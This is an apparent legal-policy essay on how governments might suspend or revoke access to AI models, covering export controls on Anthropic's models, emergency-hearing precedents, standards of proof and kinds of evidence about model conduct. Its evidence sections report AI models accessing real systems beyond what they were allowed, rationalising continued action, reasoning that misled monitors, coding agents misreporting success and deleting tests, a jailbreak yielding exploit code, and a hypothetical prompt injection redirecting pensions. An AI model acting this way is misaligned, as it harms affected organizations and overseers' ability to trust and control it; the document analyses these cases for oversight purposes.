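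Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

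Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Amazon's researchers had used this technique to get Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

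The government's side of the technical argument is harder to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another Commerce office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the center later tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That casts some doubt on whether there was an emergency, but this is Anthropic's account of the results, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

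Anthropic got a meeting within three days and both models back within three weeks, faster than many formal appeals, but it had no right to either. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide. In the same letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order. Axios reported after the partial return that it was still unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns.

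### What export control law allows

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a license for a particular export. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They take effect immediately, and Kessler testified that they do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications.

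The letter rested on two provisions. The first, Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The House members asked whether Commerce had first gone through the interagency and public notice process that the same section requires. The second is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b). According to the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, it applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds a factual basis for that risk in the models' reported abilities, but no precedent for using the regulation to restrict every foreigner.

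Lawyers also dispute whether using a model remotely is an export. A user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the vendor's servers. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was generally not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the controls already covered it. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) makes the best case for the government, arguing that the regulations control information needed to develop or use certain items, and that a model's answers could include such information, for example about cyberattack tools. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers. The reply seems right for ordinary users, but not for Anthropic's foreign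 employees who handle the weights, because they have the technology itself.

A vendor would find it very hard to raise these arguments in court. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section for export controls, 50 U.S.C. § 4821, exempts decisions under that law from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the judicial review provisions that courts normally use to decide whether an agency ignored evidence or acted arbitrarily. The two exceptions concern penalties, so a company accused of violating the controls can get a hearing, but a company that suddenly needs a license has no right to one.

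Courts can still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their authority under the statute, but the second kind is hard to win. In *FedEx v. Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit said it would intervene only if the department had plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit. The law on whether remote access counts as an export is probably too uncertain to meet that test, so Commerce might win even if a judge thought its reading was weaker.

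Legion LegalTech, a California customer that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on June 23 because its Canadian developers had lost access to the models they worked with. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the lawsuit's claim that ground lost to competitors during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact". Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left a court little to decide. An emergency order can easily end before a judge rules on it, and officials can then issue another on the same legal theory.

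The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 756.2 Appeal from an administrative action* also allows an appeal within the department. Anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS action may ask the under secretary to reconsider it. The rule excludes some actions, such as new regulations and most penalty orders, but does not appear to exclude "is informed" letters. The appellant can request an informal hearing but has no right to one, and the action stays in force unless the under secretary pauses it. In this case the appeal would have gone to Kessler, who would have had to decide whether to overrule a letter from his boss.

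### A horse trainer, a banker and a police officer

The Supreme Court has worked out the general rule on acting first in cases about people whom officials suspended from their work.

John Barchi trained harness-racing horses under a New York license. In June 1976 one of his horses finished second, and a laboratory found a stimulant in its urine. Barchi denied knowing about it and passed two lie detector tests, but state officials suspended him for 15 days. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the laboratory result justified suspending him before a hearing, because state rules presumed that a trainer was responsible for his horse's condition. But New York set no deadline for the hearing and allowed another 30 days for a ruling, so a trainer could easily serve the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. The Court therefore required the hearing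 to begin and end without appreciable delay.

In December 1986 a federal grand jury indicted James Mallen, the president of a small Iowa bank, for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC suspended him the next month. By statute it had to hold a hearing within 30 days of his request and rule within 60 days of the hearing. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously accepted this wait of up to 90 days. It considered how much the delay would hurt Mallen, why the government needed the time and how likely it was that the suspension was a mistake. The last point favored the FDIC because an independent grand jury had already found probable cause.

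Richard Homar was a police officer at a state university in Pennsylvania. On August 26, 1992, state police arrested him in a drug raid and charged him with a felony, and the university suspended him without pay the same day. Prosecutors dropped the charges on September 1, but university officials did not hear his side until September 18. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the arrest and charges justified suspending him before a hearing. It sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the hearing had come soon enough, because the suspension was much more likely to be a mistake once prosecutors dropped the charges.

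In each case officials had more than their own suspicion when they acted. Amazon's report and the NSA's review could plausibly provide similar support in June, and both were more concrete than the urgency the Pentagon asserted against Anthropic in March. The comparison with *Barchi* is harder, because no rule gave Anthropic a prompt hearing. *Homar* also suggests that officials should look again when their evidence weakens, for example when a vendor shows that weaker models can do the same thing. But Anthropic would first have had to prove that it lost something the Constitution protects, and courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries.

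### Testing the emergency separately

Aviation law has a good model for reviewing emergency revocations quickly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies pilots, mechanics and airlines, and can revoke their certificates. Normally the holder can answer the charges first, and an appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, suspends the revocation until the case ends. If the FAA declares that safety can't wait, the revocation takes effect immediately, so a pilot must stop flying before anyone has ruled on the merits.

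The pilot then has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review the declaration of emergency. An NTSB judge must rule within five days on whether letting the pilot fly during the appeal would likely compromise safety. If the judge finds that it would not, the pilot can fly again while the case continues. Either way, the NTSB must finish the whole appeal within 60 days.

Congress added the 48-hour petition in 2000. It stops the FAA from avoiding the normal procedure merely by calling something an emergency. A serious allegation may be true but not urgent, as when a mechanic falsified records years ago and no longer works on aircraft. Five days is too short to examine the facts thoroughly, but it is long enough to catch an emergency declaration that has no real basis.

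5 U.S.C. § 558(c), which covers federal licenses in general, requires an agency to give the licensee written notice of the facts and a chance "to demonstrate or achieve compliance" before it starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a license. The agency can skip this step if the licensee acted willfully or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action. If an AI model needed a federal license, this rule could protect a vendor that could fix the model's fault in a week.

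Section 558(c) did not help Anthropic, because Commerce was imposing a license requirement, not withdrawing a license. The company had needed no license for Fable 5 before June 12. Section 558 would not have applied anyway, since § 4821 of the export control law exempts the department from it. An ordinary government contract to buy a model is also unlikely to count as a license, so § 558(c) would protect few AI vendors today.

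### Does AI justify acting first?

The case for acting first is that a model can do a great deal of damage before a hearing can be held. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it withdrew. If a jailbreak works for one of them, others can copy it within hours. Turning a model off is easier to reverse than harm such as the theft of a hospital's records, which can't be undone. A vendor may also play down a fault in a product it has just launched. According to Axios, a source familiar with the government's thinking said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access".

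That argument works best when the danger is new and specific to the model. If the same request works on other models, an attacker can switch to one of them, and a shutdown adds little safety. Anthropic's tests suggest that Amazon's technique did work on other models, though they don't rule out a more dangerous jailbreak of Fable 5. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, but that claim is about the model's general power, not what the jailbreak had unlocked.

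A sudden cut-off also does harm. More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the administration that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. The Next Web reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangers, lost access while it was evaluating them. Deployers that had built the models into their own products could switch to an older Claude model, but might have to test it first. These harms are hard to compare with an attack that may never happen, which is a reason to require officials to write down the comparison before they act.

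An emergency power to cut access without a hearing can also become a bargaining tool, because a vendor that fears a shutdown may accept conditions that no law requires. The president's June 2 executive order set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it.

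On balance, officials should be able to stop a model before hearing from its vendor, but only to prevent serious harm that would probably occur in the time a hearing takes. They should also block only as much of the model's use as they need to. In June that might have meant blocking requests to find software flaws while leaving the rest of Fable 5 running, if Anthropic could have done so that day. Even when officials act quickly, they should give their reasons, because if they know enough to stop a model, they can write down what they know the same day.

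### A timetable for one case

Suppose a contractor uses a model to handle email for a federal pension agency. The model can change which bank account receives a person's pension. On Monday morning, a fraud analyst finds that the model redirected 43 pensions overnight after reading emails with hidden instructions. Two thousand more emails are waiting, and the next payments go out on Wednesday.

The agency can't hold a hearing before Wednesday, so it orders the contractor to remove the tool for changing accounts by 10 a.m. The model may still draft replies, because staff read each one before sending it. Pensioners who have really changed banks will have to wait for a clerk. The agency reverses the 43 changes and then follows this timetable, with Monday as day 0:

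| Latest day | What has to happen | What happens here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agency sends written reasons to the contractor and the vendor | It lists the 43 changes, the model version and Wednesday's payment date |
| 2 | Either company may challenge the emergency before an outside reviewer | The contractor offers to phone every claimant before a change |
| 3 | The agency hands over its evidence, with private details removed | Both companies receive the logs and the emails |
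| 7 | The reviewer rules only on whether the tool must stay off for now | It stays off, because the contractor has too few staff to make the calls |
| 14 | The companies answer the evidence in writing | The vendor shows that the contractor's software passed email text to the model as if staff had written it |
| 21 | The agency holds a hearing | The contractor demonstrates a fix |
| 28 | The agency decides whether to restore, limit or revoke access | It restores the tool, with phone checks on large pensions |
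| 30 | The stop order expires | Nothing, because the tool is already back |

The deadlines for days 2 and 7 come from the FAA procedure. A decision by day 28 is much faster than the 90 days allowed in *Mallen*, but the agency has the logs and can reproduce the failure, which the FDIC could not do with a banker's conduct. If the agency needs more time, it can extend the order once, to day 60, by giving new written reasons. If it has not revoked access on the merits by then, it must restore access.

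The expiry date is the most debatable part, because a dangerous tool could come back on if an official forgot to extend the order. A reminder a week earlier would reduce that risk. Without an expiry date, an agency has little reason to finish the case, and thousands of service members once waited for clearance rulings that never came. BIS already uses expiry dates in its temporary denial orders, which bar someone from exporting. One it issued in August 2022 ended after 180 days when the bureau did not seek renewal, according to PolicyRisk's *Belgium Man Loses Long-Ended Export Ban Appeal*. In War on the Rocks, supporters of a new emergency power over AI have also proposed strict time limits, written findings and court review.

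## How strong should the proof be, and who should bear the burden?

Suspending a model and revoking its access have very different consequences, and an official usually needs more proof to revoke access. The standard of proof is how strongly the evidence must support a fact before the official may act on it. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence does not meet that standard.

### Four standards of proof

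Adequate evidence is the weakest of the four main standards. A US agency needs it to suspend a company from government contracts or grants. One agency's grant rules (eCFR, *§ 1006.900 Adequate evidence*) define it as information "sufficient to support the reasonable belief" that something happened. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the D.C. Circuit compared it to the probable cause police need for an arrest and said uncorroborated suspicion was not enough.

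In clearance cases, DOHA judges apply a reasonable-person standard called substantial evidence to disputed facts. It is somewhat stronger than adequate evidence because the judge has heard from both sides. But reasonable people can draw opposite conclusions from the same record, so substantial evidence can support a finding that is probably wrong.

The next standard is a preponderance of the evidence, or "more likely than not". Courts use it in most civil lawsuits, and agencies use it when deciding whether to debar a contractor (exclude the contractor for a fixed period).

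Clear and convincing evidence makes a fact highly probable. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the Supreme Court required a state to have at least this much proof before permanently ending a parent's rights to a child. A preponderance standard would have split the risk of error almost equally between parent and state, although the parent had far more to lose.

None of these standards has an official percentage. When the law professor C.M.A. McCauliff surveyed federal judges in the early 1980s, they put probable cause at about 45% on average, and clear and convincing evidence at about 75%.

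Unlike a standard of proof, a standard of review sets how closely a court examines someone else's decision. Suppose an official thinks it 60% likely that a model leaked tax records, and revokes its access under a preponderance standard. A judge who would have put the likelihood at 45% may still have to uphold the revocation if the official's conclusion was reasonable. Courts generally review debarments this way, and overturn them only if they are arbitrary or unlawful (Sacilotto, *A Long Overdue Update*, 2025). The phrase "substantial evidence" causes confusion because courts mostly use it when they review an agency's findings, while DOHA judges use it to make findings. When review is lenient, the first official's standard of proof matters more, since a mistake at that stage will probably survive an appeal.

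### How agencies suspend and debar contractors

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rules, contains the closest existing model for a two-stage decision about an AI vendor. It lets an agency exclude a company from new contracts across the executive branch. The current text, *FAR Overhaul*, allows this only to protect the government, not to punish the company.

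Suppose that a company sells machine translation to several agencies and charges extra for human checks. An inspector finds invoices for 3,000 hours of checking that apparently never took place. A "suspending and debarring official" handles the case, and may use either measure:

| | Suspension | Debarment |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Adequate evidence, and a need for immediate action | A conviction, a civil judgment or, for most other grounds, a preponderance of the evidence |
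| When the exclusion starts | At once | When the agency sends notice that it proposes to debar |
| Time to respond | 30 days from the notice | 30 days from the notice |
| Length | 12 months, or 18 if prosecutors ask; longer if legal proceedings have begun | Generally no more than three years |

To judge whether the evidence is adequate, the official should consider how much there is, how credible it is and whether anything corroborates the important allegations. An indictment is enough by itself. The suspension notice must describe the problem but need not disclose the government's evidence.

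A general denial from the company won't create a factual dispute. If the company produces timesheets showing that the checks took place, the agency normally has to let it bring a lawyer, call witnesses and confront the agency's witnesses. In a suspension case, the agency doesn't have to allow this after an indictment, or if prosecutors advise that it would harm their case.

Even if the agency proves the invoices were false, it does not have to debar the company. The test is "present responsibility", meaning whether the government can trust the company now, and the company has the burden of showing that it can. The official considers 17 factors, including whether the company reported the problem itself, cooperated, disciplined those responsible and had enough time to fix what went wrong. A company that billed for work it never did may keep its contracts if it has repaid the money, dismissed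 the managers and started auditing its invoices.

Many cases end in an administrative agreement, in which the agency gives up or lifts the exclusion and the company accepts conditions. According to Sacilotto, the company typically acknowledges that grounds for exclusion exist, improves its training and oversight, and gives the agency access to records and staff. Many agencies also make the company pay for an independent monitor. An agreement usually lasts three years, and the agency can act again if the company breaks it.

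The procedure has two weaknesses that a version for AI should avoid. First, a proposal to debar a company excludes it before it has replied. Sacilotto reports that most people who commented on a recent rule change wanted to end this, but the regulators kept it, partly because they thought contracts were more likely than grants to need immediate exclusion. The preponderance standard therefore applies only to the final decision, after the company has lost business.

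The other weakness is that agencies seldom hold fact-finding hearings. Many agencies have nobody to run them, and most cases proceed through letters and meetings. Sacilotto advises companies to focus on showing present responsibility rather than only disputing the facts, because a business that depends on government work may not be able to wait for a hearing. An innocent company may therefore do better by signing an agreement than by proving its innocence.

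The government has recently rewritten its purchasing rules, but these procedures have changed little. A January 2025 rule in the Federal Register, which followed a proposal to make contract and grant procedures more consistent, expanded the list of factors from 10 to 17. It also recognized "pre-notice letters", which the government uses to ask a company to explain itself without excluding it. The wider overhaul that followed made only minimal changes to this part, according to Sacilotto. The Pentagon's contracting officers have used the new text since February 17, 2026, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026). Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) reports that regulators proposed a permanent version on September 18, with comments due by October 19. Regulators do not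 appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

Ten days after the Pentagon adopted the new text, Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion without using these procedures. Four trade associations argued in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that the exclusion amounted to a debarment. When it opposed Anthropic's request to pause the exclusion, the government had already denied debarring the company or broadly shutting it out of its trade. The exclusion is narrower than a debarment, which would cover every executive agency, but it has no end date. Debarment procedure would have given the decision to an official who was not negotiating the contract, required a preponderance of the evidence, and let Anthropic call witnesses on whether it could alter a deployed model. It would not have guaranteed Anthropic a hearing before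 the exclusion.

Whistleblower law also uses a lower standard at the first stage. When a worker complains of retaliation, investigators at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration ask whether there is "reasonable cause" to believe the complaint (OSHA, 2015). For truck drivers, that finding is enough to require the employer to take the driver back temporarily. In *Brock v. Roadway Express* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed such orders before a full hearing, but only if the employer had first learned the substance of the evidence and had a chance to answer it.

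### Setting a threshold from the cost of mistakes

An official can make two mistakes: keeping a faulty model or removing a sound one. The costs of these mistakes can show how much proof to require. Let p be the probability that the model has the alleged fault, K the loss from keeping a faulty model, and R the loss from removing a sound one. Keeping the model has an expected loss of pK. Removing it has an expected loss of (1 − p)R. Removal is the better choice when

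pK > (1 − p)R

Adding pR to both sides gives p(R + K) > R, so the official should remove the model when

p > R/(R + K)

Only the ratio between the losses matters. If both double, the threshold stays the same.

Suppose a state tax office uses a model to answer letters and issue small refunds, and an auditor suspects that the latest version misreads accounts. Over the next month, a faulty version would pay out $900,000 in duplicate refunds and send letters with wrong balances, which would cost $100,000 to correct. Switching the model off would cost $100,000 in overtime, whether or not it is faulty. So K is $900,000, the $1 million of harm minus the overtime that the office saves by leaving the model on, and R is $100,000.

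| Decision | K | R | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the model | $900,000 | $100,000 | 0.1 |
| Switch it off when a fault would do only $200,000 of harm | $100,000 | $100,000 | 0.5 |
| Switch it off after already removing its refund tool | $20,000 | $80,000 | 0.8 |

In the first row, K is nine times R, so the office should act even if the model is probably sound. In the second row, the two mistakes are equally harmful, as the preponderance standard assumes.

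The third row uses the same suspected fault as the first, but staff have already taken away the model's power to issue refunds. That costs $20,000 in overtime and prevents the $900,000 in duplicate payments, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above about 2%. A complete shutdown would then prevent only the remaining $100,000 of harm and cost another $80,000. R is now four times K, so the threshold is 0.8. If the auditor puts the chance of a fault at 30%, the office should remove the refund tool and leave the rest running. This is a good reason to make officials consider less intrusive measures first, as the supply-chain statutes do, because otherwise an official could use the danger from one tool to justify shutting down the whole model.

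A rule can allow action against a serious risk without requiring proof that the fault exists, so a threshold of 0.1 need not conflict with legal standards of proof, even though it is well below what judges mean by probable cause. Under such a rule, the office would have to prove the warning signs, such as 40 duplicate payments in the log, by adequate evidence or a preponderance. Whether a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million is too high is a separate judgment about acceptable risk.

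### Why a suspension can need less proof

The threshold of proof for a suspension should not be lower just because the suspension is short. A shorter shutdown causes smaller losses, but it also prevents less harm. In the second row of the table, the monthly losses are equal, and they would also be equal over a year.

Revocation brings costs that a short suspension avoids. Suppose the contract has a year left, and revoking access for that year would also cost the tax office $600,000 to end the contract and retrain staff. Over the year, R becomes $1.8 million and K falls to $600,000, so the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. At a 60% chance of a fault, the office should suspend the model but not revoke its access.

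A suspension also gives the office time to find out whether it was wrong. If a month of testing will settle the question, suspending the model for that month has an expected avoidable loss of $40,000, because there is a 40% chance of losing $100,000 by suspending a sound model. The expected avoidable loss would be $60,000 if the model ran during the tests, $360,000 if it stayed on all year without testing, and $720,000 if the office revoked access immediately.

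These figures assume that the tests give a clear answer and that the office restores a sound model promptly. If either assumption fails, a suspension can turn into a revocation on weaker evidence, so an agency that uses the lower standard should have to accept a deadline.

### Where the formula fails

Officials often can't estimate K. If R is $100,000 and K could be anything from $100,000 to $9.9 million, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.01. It may be easier to start with the chance of a fault and calculate how large K must be to justify removal. At a 20% chance, removal makes sense only if K is more than four times R, or $400,000. An official who doesn't know the exact loss may still know whether it would exceed that amount. This method doesn't help much with a rare disaster, such as an attack on a power grid, where both the probability and the damage are guesses.

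The formula also leaves out who suffers each loss. A vendor may lose $5 million in sales when a hospital switches off its model, while a few patients risk serious injury if the hospital keeps it on. Adding these losses together could let the vendor's revenue outweigh the patients' safety. It would also overstate the loss to society, because some of those sales would go to a competitor. Officials should list each group's possible losses separately, and should not treat an injury as acceptable just because someone else would save money.

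People who provide the estimates may have reasons to distort them. A security official may expect more blame for an attack than for a needless shutdown, and so exaggerate K. If K really equals R, claiming that it is nine times R cuts the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. The vendor has an incentive to understate K. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon official who assessed the danger was also negotiating the contract.

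For these reasons, the formula is more useful for writing rules than for deciding individual cases. A legislature or agency can use it to choose a standard of proof for each kind of measure before knowing which vendor the rule will affect. Officials who later apply the rule should still put their estimates in writing, but they shouldn't be able to lower the standard by predicting greater harm.

### Who should have to prove what?

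In formal federal hearings, whoever asks for an order must usually prove the case for it. This favors putting the burden on the government when it wants to revoke a model's access. A vendor cannot prove that a model with billions of weights has no hidden flaw. Putting the burden on the government also protects against retaliation, because an official who merely dislikes a vendor has to produce evidence of a fault.

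Those who would put the burden on the vendor point out that it built the model, profits from it and knows most about its training. Drug regulation partly works this way. A manufacturer must prove that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. To withdraw approval later on safety grounds, the Food and Drug Administration must first produce evidence that raises serious questions, and the manufacturer must then show that the drug is safe. But a drug company has already had to submit extensive trials, while an AI vendor may never have had to prove a particular safety claim. The vendor may also lack the relevant records. Anthropic said that it could not see the military's prompts on classified systems, so on some questions the Pentagon had better evidence than the company.

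The third approach is to give each side the burden in turn. In contractor debarment and clearance cases, the government proves the misconduct, and the contractor or employee then shows why they should keep their access despite it. For a model, the agency would prove the fault, and the vendor would then prove that it had fixed it. This works best in most cases because each side has to prove what it is best placed to know.

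Requiring a vendor to prove that it has fixed a fault can be unfair if that burden is impossible to meet. Under the FAR, a contractor must show its responsibility "to the satisfaction of" the official, who may be hard to satisfy. An agency should state in advance what would count as a fix. A vendor that denies the fault should have to prove a fix only after the agency proves that the fault exists. If either side withholds logs that only it has, the decision-maker should be able to assume that the logs would have hurt that side's case.

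### Matching the proof to the measure

The government should need stronger evidence as the measure becomes broader or harder to reverse. A reasonable set of standards would be:

| Measure | What the government should have to prove |
|---|---|
| Fewer permissions, such as removing a refund tool | A specific, written reason to suspect a fault that involves those permissions |
| Suspension for up to 30 days | Adequate evidence of a fault, and a likelihood of serious harm before a hearing could end |
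| Revocation of one model version | A preponderance of the evidence that this version has the fault |
| Exclusion of the vendor for a fixed period | A preponderance of the evidence that the problem lies with the vendor and affects its other products |
| Exclusion of the vendor with no end date | Clear and convincing evidence of the same |

The evidence has to be strong enough, and it has to concern the product or company being excluded. Even certain proof that one version issues duplicate refunds is little reason to distrust the vendor's other models, while proof that the vendor hid the fault from customers is a much better one. The FAR already lets an official limit a debarment to particular divisions or "commodities", so there is precedent for excluding one product without excluding the whole company.

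Security officials may object that the last standard is too high, because a competent saboteur would leave little evidence. An agency might not have clear and convincing proof of a hidden backdoor until after an attack. But with weaker evidence, it could still suspend the model, refuse updates or exclude the vendor for a fixed period. The FAR lets an official extend a debarment if the government still needs protection, but not solely on the facts that justified the original one. A similar rule for AI vendors would keep an agency from making a temporary exclusion permanent without new facts.

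The lowest standard is also open to abuse. An official could take away a model's permissions one at a time, each on a modest suspicion, until the deployer could no longer use the model for its main purpose. Once the restrictions together have that effect, the agency should have to meet the standard for a suspension.

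## What counts as evidence about a model's conduct?

An official applying any of these standards will mostly have six kinds of evidence to go on:

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it can prove | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action logs | The deployer, sometimes the vendor | What the model did, when and with which tools | They may leave out what the model read, or include its own unreliable explanations |
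| Incident reports | Whoever ran the system that failed | That a failure can happen outside a laboratory | Early explanations are often wrong, and nobody counts the uneventful days |
| Replayed scenarios | Anyone with the log and the same model version | Which conditions make the failure more or less likely | The model restarts partway through a task, in a simulation it may recognize |
| Test results | Whoever ran the test | How often a version fails at set tasks | The tasks may not resemble real work |
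| The vendor's declarations | The vendor | How it trained the model and which safeguards it runs | The vendor has a commercial interest in the answer |
| Outside reviews | The reviewer, using the vendor's material | Whether an informed outsider agrees with the vendor | The vendor may choose what the reviewer sees |

A log can establish that a failure happened once. Finding out why usually takes a replay, and finding out how often takes a test.

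### Reading the logs

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). In September, it published a much longer account that added a fourth incident. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice target. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

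Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model read, wrote and did. The search missed some tests that also had internet access. The company found those tests in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the fourth incident was among them. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. So a vendor that reports finding no incidents in its logs should say which logs it searched and how.

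Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that their targets were part of a simulation. By September its researchers had taken the outputs that one of the models, Mythos 5, received during its incident and shown them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly said the system was real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it carry on, and that the company should not have inferred the model's beliefs from its statements. An official who ruled on the model in August would have relied on an explanation that Anthropic dropped six weeks after giving it.

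A model's written reasoning can mislead automated monitors as well as people. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning, leaving only its instructions, actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

Logs can also make a model look better than it is. In one incident, an unreleased research model recognized that it was inside a real company's system and stopped. A reviewer who saw only the log might have credited it with caution. But when Anthropic restarted the model from that point many times, it backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of the replays.

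A log also should not rely on the model's own summary of its work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI to write software, and found that the model seriously misrepresented its success in around 2% of them. One model reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. A log would have exposed this only if it recorded the deletion itself.

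### How much does a clean test prove?

Suppose a version fails in a fraction p of its runs, and that one run doesn't affect another. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95% confidence, a version that passes n runs in a row has a failure rate below about 3/n.

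The next table applies this to a model that takes 100,000 actions a day, assuming that each test run stands for one action:

| Test result | Failure rates compatible with it | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| None in 300 runs | Up to 1% | Up to 1,000 |
| None in 3,000 runs | Up to 0.1% | Up to 100 |
| None in 300,000 runs | Up to 0.001% | Up to 1 |
| 2 in 1,000 runs | About 0.02% to 0.7% | About 20 to 700 |

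The last row would probably cause the most argument at a hearing. The agency could say that the model may fail 700 times a day, the vendor could say 20, and both figures would be within the range. Two failures prove that the fault exists but leave its frequency very uncertain. More runs would narrow the range, and whoever bears the burden of proof has the most reason to pay for them. A vendor that must show a failure rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the vendor needs about 4,700 runs in total, with no other failure.

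These calculations assume that runs are independent, but in many tests they aren't. If an evaluator writes 30 scenarios and runs each one ten times, there are 300 runs but perhaps only 30 separate pieces of evidence, because a model that handles a scenario well once will often do so again. In the worst case, the upper limit is 3/30, or 10%, instead of 3/300, or 1%.

A rate also depends heavily on what the evaluator counts. According to TechSpot, Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about 0.004%. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful 82% of the time, a rate almost 20,000 times as high. The first figure covers several models and many exercises, most of which presumably had a legitimate solution, while in the later exercise another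 AI system actively tried to provoke bad behavior. Neither figure measures how often Mythos 5 would misbehave in an ordinary office, and Anthropic doesn't know how often the conditions that provoked it arise in real use.

Test conditions can hide failures as well as exaggerate them. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not predict the incidents, partly because it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The real runs also lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a short test might have ended before anything went wrong. Logs from real work, like those Zhang used, avoid some of these problems. But they cover only the tasks those users gave the model, so a hospital can't learn much from programmers' sessions.

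### Where does the fault lie?

A failure may come from the weights, the surrounding software, the deployer's settings, the instructions or an attacker. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to write to claimants, and some letters reach the wrong people. The office can rerun the same cases and change one part at a time:

| Possible source | What may have gone wrong | What to change in the rerun |
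|---|---|---|
| Weights | The version confuses people with similar names | Put another version in the same system |
| Surrounding software | A search tool returns the wrong file | Give the model the right file directly |
| Deployer's settings | The office let the model change addresses by itself | Take away that permission |
| Instructions | Nobody told the model to compare dates of birth | Add the instruction |
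| Attacker | Someone sent an email containing a false address | Remove the email |

If changing one part of the system stops the errors, that part probably contributed, but it may not be the only cause. For example, another version of the model might detect that the search tool had returned the wrong file and request help. Replacing the model would then stop the errors even though the tool was still broken. The office therefore needs to test each change separately before it attributes the errors to the model version.

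Anthropic's incidents had several causes and involved no attacker. A company that built the tests for Anthropic ran a misconfigured environment. The instructions were wrong about internet access and did not say which systems the model was allowed to interact with. Anthropic had also switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in these tests. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environment had been properly isolated. It still considers the models' conduct a separate failure, because a model should behave acceptably when other protections fail.

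The replays suggest that different versions needed different remedies. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. Evidence that the business was real made almost no difference, as the model kept using the company's system in 67% of replays with that evidence and 69% without it. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a clear instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A deployer could reasonably keep that version and write better instructions.

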